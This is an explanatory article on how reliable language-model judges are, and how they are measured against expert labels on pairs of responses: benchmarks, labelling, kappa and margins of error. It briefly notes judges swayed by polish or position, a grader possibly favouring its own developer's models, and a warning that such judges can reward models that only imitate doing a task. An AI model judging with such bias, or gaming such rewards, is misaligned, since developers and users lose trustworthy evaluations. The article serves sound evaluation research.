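# The reliability of language models as judges: measuring their accuracy against human experts on pairs of responses

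## What a judge model does and why it has to be checked

A judge model is a language model that evaluates what other language models have written. It takes a prompt and one or more responses, and either scores a response or chooses between two. Researchers use judge models to compare chatbots. Developers use them to filter training data and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Most papers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

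A simple program can mark a task that has an answer key, but a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has none. For a long time researchers scored open-ended texts like this with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these formulas assume someone can write down a target, and that they work poorly on open-ended text. A good blog post may get a low score because it shares almost no phrases with the reference.

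People can judge the responses instead, but that takes time and money. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their raters $20 for every 20 questions to judge short chatbot answers. Professional work costs far more to judge. When Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked experienced professionals to compare documents, spreadsheets and other work products from their own occupations, each comparison took over an hour on average. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Six models make 15 pairings, so a test of 80 questions requires 1,200 comparisons.

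The use of judge models has grown faster than the practice of checking them. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a judge model. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers compared the judge's verdicts with people's.

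### One pair and its verdict

In a conversation printed by Zheng and colleagues, a user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how that affects daily life. Response A keeps repeating, in slightly different words, that the money supply increases. Response B explains possible effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, an OpenAI model acting as the judge, picked B because A was repetitive and gave no clear examples.

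In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to one prompt and names the better one or calls a tie. In single scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a mark (from 1 to 10 in this study) or a pass or fail. Single scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many models, because the judge doesn't have to compare every pair. The scores also convert easily into comparisons, with the higher score winning. But two responses of slightly different quality often get the same mark.

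GPT-4's verdict that B is better may be wrong, so qualified people read the same pair and record their own verdict, called the expert label. Researchers treat this label as the truth when they measure the judge's accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which its verdict matches the expert label. A win rate instead compares the competing models, and is the share of pairs in which model A's response beats model B's. A win rate calculated from the experts' verdicts may differ from one calculated from the judge's verdicts on the same pairs.

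A judge can give a clear explanation for a wrong verdict, so reading the explanation can't replace an expert label. In another example from the study, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One response gives the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 judged the second correct, adding $100, $90 and $90 to get $295. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 found when asked the question without the two responses. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the responses had misled it. Current models get this sum right, but the example still shows why checkers want a label from someone who has worked out the answer independently.

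### The 2023 agreement study

Much of the confidence in judge models comes from this study. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered the questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students whom the researchers classed as expert-level, then compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. They drew these from about 30,000 votes the site had collected in a month.

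"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" defines agreement between two kinds of voter as the probability that a randomly chosen voter of each kind will cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. Human agreement is measured between two different people. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, since a vote can go to A, to B or to a tie. With ties left out, the figures rose to 85% and 81%, against 50% for guessing. On the follow-up questions too, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

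The 85% figure calls for caution because it is based on 859 of the 1,343 votes and probably leaves out the close calls. The researchers excluded votes where GPT-4 or the human had called a tie. They also counted it as a tie when GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places.

Zheng and colleagues point out a second problem with comparing a judge's agreement rate to the rate among humans. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so it scores twice as high as the humans just by siding with the majority. The researchers therefore also computed how often an individual person agrees with the majority vote, which sets an upper limit for any judge. That limit was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 66% is well below the 81% limit,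 so its judgments look less human than the first comparison suggested.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made a fairer comparison on three existing collections of human ratings from software engineering, which covered code summaries, notes describing a code change, and code readability. They held out each rater in turn, scored that person against the median of the other raters, and compared the result with the judge's score against the median of the whole panel. On all three collections, the judge that the original researchers had reported as best scored below the human baseline overall. On some items that the raters disagreed about, the judge still seemed to beat them. But when He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place, that person also seemed to beat the other humans on the disputed code summaries, so part of the apparent advantage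 came from how the scores were calculated.

### Why one good result does not cover the next judge

The 2023 result comes from one judge, one set of questions and one generation of models. The level of agreement can differ greatly if any of these changes.

With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 64% of the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-3.5 on 54% and Anthropic's Claude on 53%. Without ties, the rates were 87%, 83% and 84%, which makes the three judges look almost interchangeable. But leaving out ties hides that GPT-3.5 and Claude gave fewer clear verdicts than GPT-4.

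The choice of pairs matters at least as much. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% when the competing models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. A test full of lopsided pairs will therefore overstate any judge's reliability. For a more severe test, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, assembled 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. They discarded or rewrote pairs where the choice was a matter of taste, and experts agreed on 94% of the labels. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the pairs drawn from ordinary data. It was right on 73.1% with the same prompt when the pairs were chosen to mislead a judge, typically because the wrong response had the more polished tone or format.

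The tasks differ too, and so does the level of agreement that is possible on them. Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader from GPT-5 for the professional work products in their study. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare research reports produced by AI systems. *MKA* (2026) also covers professional tasks, but its judge checks one factual criterion at a time, such as whether a computed value is correct, and marks it pass or fail.

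| Study | What the judge assessed | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Chatbot answers, first turn, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work products | 66% | 71% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | AI-produced research reports | 68% | 58% |
| *MKA* | Factual pass/fail criteria | 96.2% | 99.8% |

A report on a judge model should include both its accuracy and how it compares with human agreement, because one doesn't establish the other. The judge of research reports exceeded human agreement but matched the individual expert only 68% of the time. That experiment had only ten pairs, with five experts on each, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The judge in *MKA* was nearly always right, even though it fell short of human agreement.

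Agreement among judge models is poor evidence that they agree with human experts, because models can share a mistake. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared verdicts on replies to hateful posts using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In pairwise comparison, the judge OLMo 2 32B reached an average kappa of 0.39 with other language models and only 0.107 with experts.

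A judge has to be checked again as the models it grades improve, because better responses are harder to judge. Newer judges may have closed the gap with human experts on some tasks, but He and colleagues found no consistent gain over older judges when they ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on their software data. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the outputs of weaker models, because those are easy to tell from a professional's work. Agreement was lower on the outputs of capable OpenAI models, possibly because the grader was also an OpenAI model and favoured them. Such biases are one reason to examine more than the average agreement. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that judges of instruction following do worse as the quality of the responses rises.

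### Three uses, three standards

How accurate a judge must be depends on how its verdict is used. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) gives the example of a judge that agrees with the reference on 60% of pairs. Such a judge does no harm if it can only break ties among answers that are already acceptable, but it is dangerous if it can overrule a correct consensus.

The most demanding use of a judge model is relying on a single verdict, for instance when software shows a user whichever of two answers the judge preferred and nobody checks the choice. With only one verdict, errors can't average out. Even a judge with 88% accuracy is wrong on about one pair in eight, and a verdict doesn't reliably show whether it is one of the wrong ones.

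Errors matter less when estimating a win rate, because those in opposite directions cancel. Suppose experts prefer model A on 60 of 100 pairs and model B on the other 40, and the judge agrees with them on 80. If 10 errors go against each model, the judge still reports a 60% win rate for A, matching the experts. If all 20 go against A, the judge's accuracy is still 80%, but it reports a 40% win rate for A and picks the wrong winner.

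Choosing among responses raises a different difficulty, which Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate responses. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the software kept the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n selection. Across all responses the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, which many teams would accept. Landesberg then asked how much of the possible gain the judge had captured:

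recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

The answer was 21%. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew good responses from every model and others drew poor ones, and the judge's scores tracked that well. But a selector only chooses among responses to the same prompt, and within a prompt the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time, and the software had to break ties for the top score at random.

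On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21% with single scores to 61% when GPT-5 saw both responses together. Some of those pairs were very easy, which inflates the figure, and the improvement was less reliable when choosing among four responses. Landesberg accepts that an overall measure of agreement can still be appropriate for comparing whole models across many prompts.

In the reinforcement learning methods that Wen and colleagues consider, a model writes several responses to one prompt and learns from how the judge scores each relative to the others, so the judge has to rank the whole group rather than only pick the best. On their test, the best judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.609 with the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match; people reached 0.755. A judge's errors also have wider effects in training than in a benchmark. Zeng and colleagues warned that if judges cannot tell instruction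 following from surface polish, developers risk advancing models that are good at imitating a capable assistant but worse at carrying out the task.

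## Collecting response pairs with expert-verified labels

A judge's measured accuracy depends on which pairs are in the labelled set (the items with expert labels) and whether those labels are correct. For example, IF-RewardBench, the test of instruction following by Wen and colleagues, contains 842 instructions, 6,011 responses and 9,145 pairs in which annotators (the people who supply the labels) confirmed that one response is better. The team spent about $15,000 on it, or roughly $1.64 a pair.

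### Choosing instructions and generating responses

Wen and colleagues began with about 24,600 instructions from real applications and 14 published benchmarks. They also had a language model make simple requests harder by adding constraints, each a single checkable requirement such as a length limit or a tone. Language models scored the instructions for quality and complexity, and the team kept those with high scores and thinned out near-duplicates. People then read the remaining instructions and removed any that were ambiguous or contradictory, that no language model could carry out, or that needed highly specialised knowledge, which left 3,978. The team cut these to 2,459 to balance the number and kinds of constraints, and 842 reached the finished set.

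Because the benchmark leaves out specialist instructions, a judge that does well on it can check requirements that an educated generalist can check. Its score is little evidence of how well it would judge legal drafting or medical advice.

Of the 842 instructions, 393 are single requests and 202 come at the end of a longer conversation. The other 247 involve a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything.

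Sixteen language models of very different strength supplied the responses, but all eight responses to any one instruction came from the same model. Two responses from one model usually read alike. If they came from different models, a judge might pick the right one for its more polished style without checking any of the constraints. The better response was the longer one in 49.35% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the longer response would do no better than chance.

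Because of this control, a judge that is easily swayed by style will show less of that weakness on IF-RewardBench than it will when comparing two different models, whose styles do differ. Developers often use judges for such comparisons.

### Guidelines and independent labels

Wen and colleagues broke every instruction into a checklist of constraints, because annotators who only say which response follows an instruction better may each weigh the requirements differently. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and annotators corrected them, checking for items that were vague, missing, invented, wrongly paraphrased or replaced by a later message. Each item had to contain one requirement and make sense on its own.

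Annotators then marked each checklist item as followed or not followed and gave a short reason. Under the guidelines, a constraint that was only partly met counted as not followed, so a 1,003-word response would fail a 1,000-word limit. Annotators also had to ignore any requirement that was not on the checklist and read each constraint in the context of the whole conversation.

Two annotators labelled each response independently. An inspector then reviewed every response on which they differed, plus about a third of the others, and the group discussed the differences until they reached a consensus. Reviewing some of the labels on which the annotators agreed can catch mistakes that both of them made.

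Three of the source benchmarks, which supplied 218 of the 842 instructions, came with programs that check the constraints, so the team used those instead of human labelers. A simple program can't check many constraints, even some that sound mechanical. For example, to check that ten titles have at most eight words each, a program first has to work out which parts of the response are titles.

In the first round the two annotators gave the same label 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. The gap between the two figures comes from the way kappa allows for chance:

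kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Most responses followed most of their constraints, so two annotators who marked nearly everything "followed" would often agree without reading carefully. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 76%. The annotators agreed 92% of the time, which is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### Turning labels into pairs

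The labels so far describe single responses, but a test of pairwise comparison needs pairs with a clear winner. An example instruction from Wen and colleagues asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. One response, "I see three green trees in the street", meets every requirement and lists its eight letters correctly. Another, "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat", also has a list but uses 13 letters. A third, "She sees bees at the tree", uses only seven letters but is two words short and has no list.

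The sentence about trees beats both of the others. The cat and the bees are harder to rank. The cat meets three constraints and the bees meet two, but the bees win on the number of letters. Making the cat the winner would assume that all constraints matter equally, and the instruction doesn't say so. Wen and colleagues therefore left such pairs out. Write j(v, k) = 1 if response v follows constraint k, and 0 if it does not. Response v beats response u only when

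j(v, k) ≥ j(u, k) for every constraint k, and j(v, k) > j(u, k) for at least one.

Two annotators then checked each pair that passed this rule. They removed pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but the supposed loser broke it less badly, since a yes-or-no label treats a response ten words over a limit the same as one a thousand words over. They also removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style or writing quality, or in which the loser was better written. They kept the 71.2% of pairs that both annotators found correct and unambiguous.

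During this check the annotators also reviewed the earlier labels. They agreed with the final labels 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87, which Wen and colleagues describe as almost perfect. But the annotators could see the earlier labels and the reasons for them, so the 0.87 doesn't measure how well people agree when they work independently. The mix of items had also changed. Chance agreement in this round works out to about 62%, and at that level the first round's 92% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.79. So roughly half of the rise from 0.67 to 0.87 could have happened without any improvement in the labelling. The 0.67 is the better measure of how consistently people apply these guidelines.

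### Writing a response that is meant to fail

Zeng and colleagues took 100 of the 419 pairs in their benchmark, LLMBar, from existing collections of human preferences. For the other 319, they set out to produce one response that followed the instruction and another that looked good but did not follow it.

One method starts from two similar instructions. In one example, the first is to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and the second is to explain how to calculate the surface area of a cube. A weak model answered the first with just a number. A stronger model answered the second with a fluent explanation of the general formula. As a reply to the first instruction, that explanation reads well but doesn't give the area.

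The researchers then tried to keep only the pairs that a judge would get wrong. They ran four judges based on ChatGPT on each candidate pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts, and dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. In the cube example, they changed the weak model's wrong answer of 144 to 96, because otherwise neither response would have been correct.

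In one of the existing pairs they discarded as a matter of taste, the instruction asked for any question with a yes-or-no answer, and the responses were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The original collection recorded the lunch question as better. They repaired other pairs. An instruction to "invert" a sentence about snow-covered trees might mean negating it or changing the word order, so they rewrote the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and corrected one of the responses.

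To measure human agreement, Zeng and colleagues drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two of the paper's authors who had not helped build the set. The two agreed on 75 pairs, or 94%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. They agreed on 18 of the 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of the 60 misleading ones, so there is no sign that people disagree more on pairs chosen to fool a judge.

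The 94% agreement is far above the 63% that people reached on MT-Bench with ties included. The difference comes partly from asking a narrower question, since whether a response follows an instruction is less a matter of taste than which response is better, and partly from removing pairs on which people were likely to disagree.

### Who the experts are

The experts' qualifications differ widely between studies. IF-RewardBench used 22 annotators who held or were studying for a degree and had passed a qualifying test. Half had studied computer science and six had studied literature. LLMBar drew its experts from its own authors. *VerifiQuant* (2026), a study of financial calculations by language models, had five people with training in finance decide, for each of 80 questions, whether a system should calculate an answer, request missing information, ask for clarification or decline.

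Students are expert enough to check many of the constraints in IF-RewardBench, such as the number of words in a sentence, because this only takes careful reading. Other judgments need knowledge that a test of general competence doesn't measure. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a guide to documenting judge models, cites earlier research on data from marginalised communities, in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not.

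The choice of labellers can matter a lot. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compared its authors' labels for privacy problems with the majority label from paid online workers on a small set of 60 responses. Kappa was 0.62 on whether a response leaked information and only 0.39 on whether it left out something it should have included. A judge that matched one group perfectly would get these same kappas when scored against the other.

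Some "expert" labels are partly the work of a model. For *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024), online workers and GPT-4 models labelled whether responses met their constraints. The researchers reviewed only the 28.3% of cases in which these labels conflicted, and called the final result "Expert". *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) rejects that term for one of its own benchmarks. People scored 15 of the benchmark's 54 directories, and a model labelled the other 39. The researchers had tuned this model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones, on average. A judge's accuracy on those 39 directories therefore measures its agreement with another model.

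### What discarding unclear pairs does to the score

Once a judge is in use, nobody removes the unclear pairs first. Suppose a judge is right on 88% of the pairs that survive checking but on only 60% of those the annotators threw out. If 71.2% of pairs survive, as in IF-RewardBench, its accuracy on the whole collection is

0.712 × 88% + 0.288 × 60% = 80%.

The 60% figure is invented, and for some discarded pairs no figure would make sense because neither response is better. The judge will usually pick a winner anyway, and that verdict will count towards a win rate or a reward like any other.

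Limiting a labelled set to items on which all the human raters agree can greatly raise a model's measured agreement with them. He and colleagues analysed ratings of 400 commit messages, which are notes describing code changes. GPT-4 and six people scored how well each message captured the change. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, was 0.41 overall. It was 0.87 on messages to which all six people gave the same score and 0.15 on those where their scores differed by two points or more. Keeping only the unanimous messages would therefore have raised the measured agreement from 0.41 to 0.87, but left only 34 of the 400 messages.

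The pattern did not hold when the question was how well a message explained the reason for the change. GPT-4's agreement (alpha) was 0.58 on the unanimous messages and 0.63 on the most disputed ones. If unanimous items all have nearly the same score, alpha is low even when the judge is rarely far off.

The kind of pair removed from a benchmark also matters. The annotators of IF-RewardBench removed pairs in which the worse response was better written. LLMBar has hundreds of pairs with a similar conflict between polish and following instructions, and such pairs often misled GPT-4. Cleaning a set can therefore remove the pairs most likely to expose a judge's weakness, while filtering for pairs that fool judges overrepresents them. Neither benchmark estimates how often a judge will be right on a particular developer's pairs. To estimate that, the developer needs a random sample of those pairs,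 including the unclear ones, and a record of how many the experts could not decide.

### Hiding the judge's scores from the annotators

An expert who can see the judge's verdict may be influenced by it. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had language models play the controller in a recorded flight and used GPT-5.5 to score their radio messages from 1 to 5. One expert then rescored 180 of them. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.60 between the expert and the judge on overall quality. But the annotation files showed the judge's scores next to the blank fields for the expert's scores, which the researchers acknowledge probably inflated the agreement.

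The expert's scores were on average 0.79 points higher than the judge's, so the expert did not simply copy them. We don't know how much the two would have differed if the expert had not seen the judge's scores. There was also only one expert, so there is no measure of agreement between humans to compare with the 0.60.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this kind of influence in a larger experiment, in which 410 annotators labelled subjective material with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The researchers scored the model against these assisted labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. On some labels, its F1 was up to 0.56 higher than against the labels of unassisted people. An expert who reviews and approves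 a judge's verdicts is in much the same position as the annotators who saw suggestions.

Blind labelling avoids the problem and takes little extra work. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) hid the judge's scores and the models' names from its authors while they labelled. It used 540 items to improve the judge's prompt and kept another 108 for testing, since a prompt adjusted to fit certain labels will naturally agree with them. *VerifiQuant* showed its finance annotators no system's output and froze the majority labels before scoring any system, which stops anyone from reconsidering a label just because a system disagreed with it.

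Even when raters label blind, the rule for combining their labels can introduce mistakes. For *Tiny Moves* (2026), two raters worked without seeing each other's labels or the judge's, and an error counted only if both had flagged it. If one rater spots a real error and the other overlooks it, the error doesn't count, and a judge that finds it is marked wrong.

### When people and the judge read the standard differently

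People and a judge model may apply different standards even when they follow the same written instructions. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared methods of making a model write about a chosen topic. A judge model, OLMo 2 32B, rated the texts 0, 1 or 2 on several criteria. The authors rated 1,200 of the texts using the judge's instructions, without knowing which method had produced each one. Their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.779 on whether the topic was present but only 0.456 on instruction following.

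Much of the disagreement came from 176 texts that the authors scored 1 and the judge scored 2. In a typical case, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the text defined the word "belief". The judge treated this as a relevant answer, while the authors thought the text only elaborated on the prompt without explaining any particular belief.

The written standard supports both readings. Raters had to consider only whether the text was on the same topic as the instruction, and a definition of belief clearly is. They also had to give a 1 to a text that merely commented on the instruction or specified it further. The authors gave more weight to the second rule than the judge did.

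Agreement among the human raters did not reveal this. The authors' average kappa across the criteria was 0.82 on 30 texts that they all rated. People who work together can share an interpretation that they never wrote down. Researchers can find it in a trial round by reading the cases where people and the judge differ, and then rewrite the standard before labelling the main set. If they rewrite it after seeing the judge's results on the main set, they risk changing the standard so that the judge's errors count as correct.

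### How wrong labels change the measured accuracy

Even careful labelling leaves some mistakes. Suppose every pair has two possible verdicts, the judge is right on a share a of them, and the labels are right on a share h. The judge's verdict matches the label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because with only two options two wrong verdicts must be the same. If the judge's errors are independent of the labelling errors, these cases have probabilities a·h and (1 − a)(1 − h), so

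observed agreement = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h).

Take a judge that is right 95% of the time and labels that are right 94% of the time. The observed agreement is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896, or 89.6%. Even a perfect judge would score only 94%. Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy behind an observed figure:

a = (observed agreement − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

An observed 88% would then mean a true accuracy of (0.88 − 0.06) / 0.88, or about 93%.

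The value of h is hard to establish. The 94% from LLMBar is how often two experts agreed, and when they disagree only one of them is wrong. If each expert is right with probability h and their errors are independent, they agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². An agreement of 94% then implies that each is right about 97% of the time. With that value of h, the observed 88% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 90.5%, rather than the 93% obtained by setting h to 94%. Experts can also share mistakes, in which case h is lower than their agreement suggests. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that such corrections need known human error rates, and that any uncertainty about those rates carries over into the corrected result.

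Independence is a strong assumption too. A pair that is hard for people is often hard for a judge, and Zeng and colleagues note that an engaging tone can mislead both. When the judge and the labellers make the same mistake, it counts as a success for the judge. Let s be the share of all pairs on which both are wrong. Then

observed agreement = 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − h) + 2s.

If the judge repeats exactly half of the labelling mistakes, the observed figure equals its true accuracy. If it repeats more than half, the observed figure is too high. With labels that are 94% right, an observed 88% could mean any of the following:

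| Share of labelling mistakes the judge repeats | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| About 7% (independent errors) | 93% |
| Half | 88% |
| 88% | 83% |
| All | 82% |

The 83% comes from an assumption that researchers have used. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge trained and tested on labels from another language model. Those labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. The paper estimates the judge's accuracy against human labels by assuming that the judge was equally likely to agree with the model's label whether that label was right or wrong. This is plausible for a judge trained on those labels, since it may have learned their mistakes. Under this assumption, the correction lowers the observed accuracy, whereas the formula for independent errors raises it.

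Determining which correction applies requires new labels. Experts who have seen neither the old labels nor the judge's verdicts can relabel a random sample of pairs, including pairs on which the judge and the old label agree. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* rechecked only the disagreements. This approach misses every error that the judge and the old labels share. It also biases the judge's score upward, because each changed label turns a disagreement into an agreement.

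## Running the judge and measuring its agreement with experts

After experts label the pairs, the judge model evaluates the same pairs, and researchers count how often its verdicts match the experts' labels. They have to settle several details before the first run, because each can change the measured accuracy by several percentage points, and a choice made after seeing the results can favour the judge.

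### Fixing the prompt and the model version

A result applies only to the model, prompt and settings that were tested. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 language models could stand in for a human labeller on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when the researchers tried up to five ways of prompting and counted a pass with any of them.

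The model itself can also change, because companies update the models behind their services, sometimes without notice, and eventually retire them. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which three chatbot benchmarks used as a judge and which OpenAI is retiring. The JudgeArena software saves a record of every run, including the judge, the prompt, the date, the software versions and the limit on how much text the judge can read. The text limit matters for instruction following because the judge can't check a word count or a required closing line if the software cuts off the end of a long response.

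### Both orders, ties and missing verdicts

Judge models often favour a response because of its position, so the judge should see each pair twice, once with A first and once with B first. Sometimes the verdict changes. Suppose a judge reads 200 pairs, gives the same verdict in both orders on 180, and matches the experts on 166 of those. Its accuracy depends on how the researchers count the other 20:

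| Rule for the 20 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 166 / 180 = 92% |
| Count each as half right | 176 / 200 = 88% |
| Count each as wrong | 166 / 200 = 83% |

Half credit makes sense if the software will pick at random whenever the judge contradicts itself, since a random pick is right half the time. Counting these pairs as wrong makes sense if users need a definite answer. If researchers leave these pairs out, they should report how many there were, because the 92% was calculated without them.

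Lushtaku and colleagues avoid some all-or-nothing verdicts by having the judge score both responses from 0 to 10. They convert the scores into a probability that B is better:

P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that B is better. If the judge scores A at 6 and B at 9 in one order, the probability is 0.71. If it scores A at 8 and B at 7 in the other order, the probability is 0.43. The average is 0.57, a weak preference for B.

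Experts and the judge also need the same options. If the experts may call a tie and the judge may not, the judge will be wrong on every tied pair. If neither may call a tie, some labels will record an arbitrary choice between two good answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* describes this problem for ratings in general, where a single "correct" label can hide the fact that several ratings are reasonable.

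Some outputs contain no usable verdict, perhaps because the text is empty or cut off. Dropping those pairs can make the judge look more accurate than it is, especially if it fails most often on long or difficult ones. A simple rule is to retry a fixed number of times and then count a missing verdict as wrong. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had models check the labels of a grammar test. When one model kept returning nothing for a batch of 12 sentences, they split the batch in half and sent it again. They had also fixed their labels, measures and decision rules before collecting any model answers, so they could not adjust the rules to suit the results.

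### Keeping tuning pairs out of the test

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to tune the judge on data that does not overlap with the human-labelled items, and to choose the items for labelling at random. Otherwise some of the judge's measured accuracy may be luck. Suppose five prompts each have a true accuracy of 85%, and a researcher tries them all on the same 200 pairs. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the highest score would be about 88% on average. Prompts given to one model share many errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but testing the chosen prompt on fresh pairs removes it.

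It's safer to split the data by instruction than by pair. IF-RewardBench, the test of instruction following described above, has about 11 pairs for each instruction. If a researcher uses some of them for tuning and others for testing, they may fit the prompt to an instruction that is also in the test. Any worked examples in the judge's prompt should also come from the tuning pairs.

### The accuracy of 88% and its margin of error

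Suppose the judge now reaches a definite verdict on all 200 pairs and matches the experts on 176, an accuracy of 88%. Another 200 pairs of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, with p as the accuracy and n as the number of pairs, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

which gives 83.5% to 92.5%. The Wilson interval, a version that works better for small samples and for accuracies near 100%, gives 82.8% to 91.8%. So the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 92%. Halving the width of that range would take about 800 pairs.

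This calculation treats the pairs as independent. Eleven pairs from one instruction give less information than eleven pairs from different instructions, because a judge that misreads the instruction may get all of them wrong. Lushtaku and colleagues use a bootstrap to account for this. They draw instructions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the measure on all the pairs from those instructions. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

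Accuracy also says nothing about which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose experts prefer model A on 100 of the 200 pairs and model B on the other 100, and the judge's verdicts are as follows:

| | Experts prefer A | Experts prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 92 | 16 |
| Judge picks B | 8 | 84 |

The judge makes twice as many mistakes in A's favour as in B's. Two measures separate these errors:

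sensitivity = judge picks A / experts prefer A = 92 / 100 = 92%

specificity = judge picks B / experts prefer B = 84 / 100 = 84%

A and B each have to refer to a particular model here. If A just means the response shown first, the two figures measure the judge's preference for a position and can't be used to determine whether it favours a model.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models for finance, shows that two judges with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Two judge models marked responses as acceptable or not, and an author then labelled the same responses. The author's labels agreed with DeepSeek's verdicts 91.4% of the time and with Claude Sonnet 5's 90.0% of the time. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the author accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the author rejected. The researchers reported DeepSeek's verdicts, partly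 because it was less likely to give credit for borderline answers.

### Kappa and Youden's J

Kappa corrects the 88% for chance agreement. The experts chose A 50% of the time and the judge chose it 54% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.50 × 0.54 + 0.50 × 0.46 = 50% of pairs, and

kappa = (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges using about 541,000 judgments, and argue that raw agreement systematically overstates how well a judge can tell responses apart. In an early example from *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, agreed with people on more than 80% of verdicts about trivia answers but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa.

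Youden's J combines sensitivity and specificity:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.92 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.76.

J and kappa are equal here because the experts preferred each model equally often. If experts preferred A on 90% of pairs and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy would rise to 91% and its kappa would fall to 0.61, but J would stay at 0.76. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between test sets where experts preferred A at different rates, even for the same judge.

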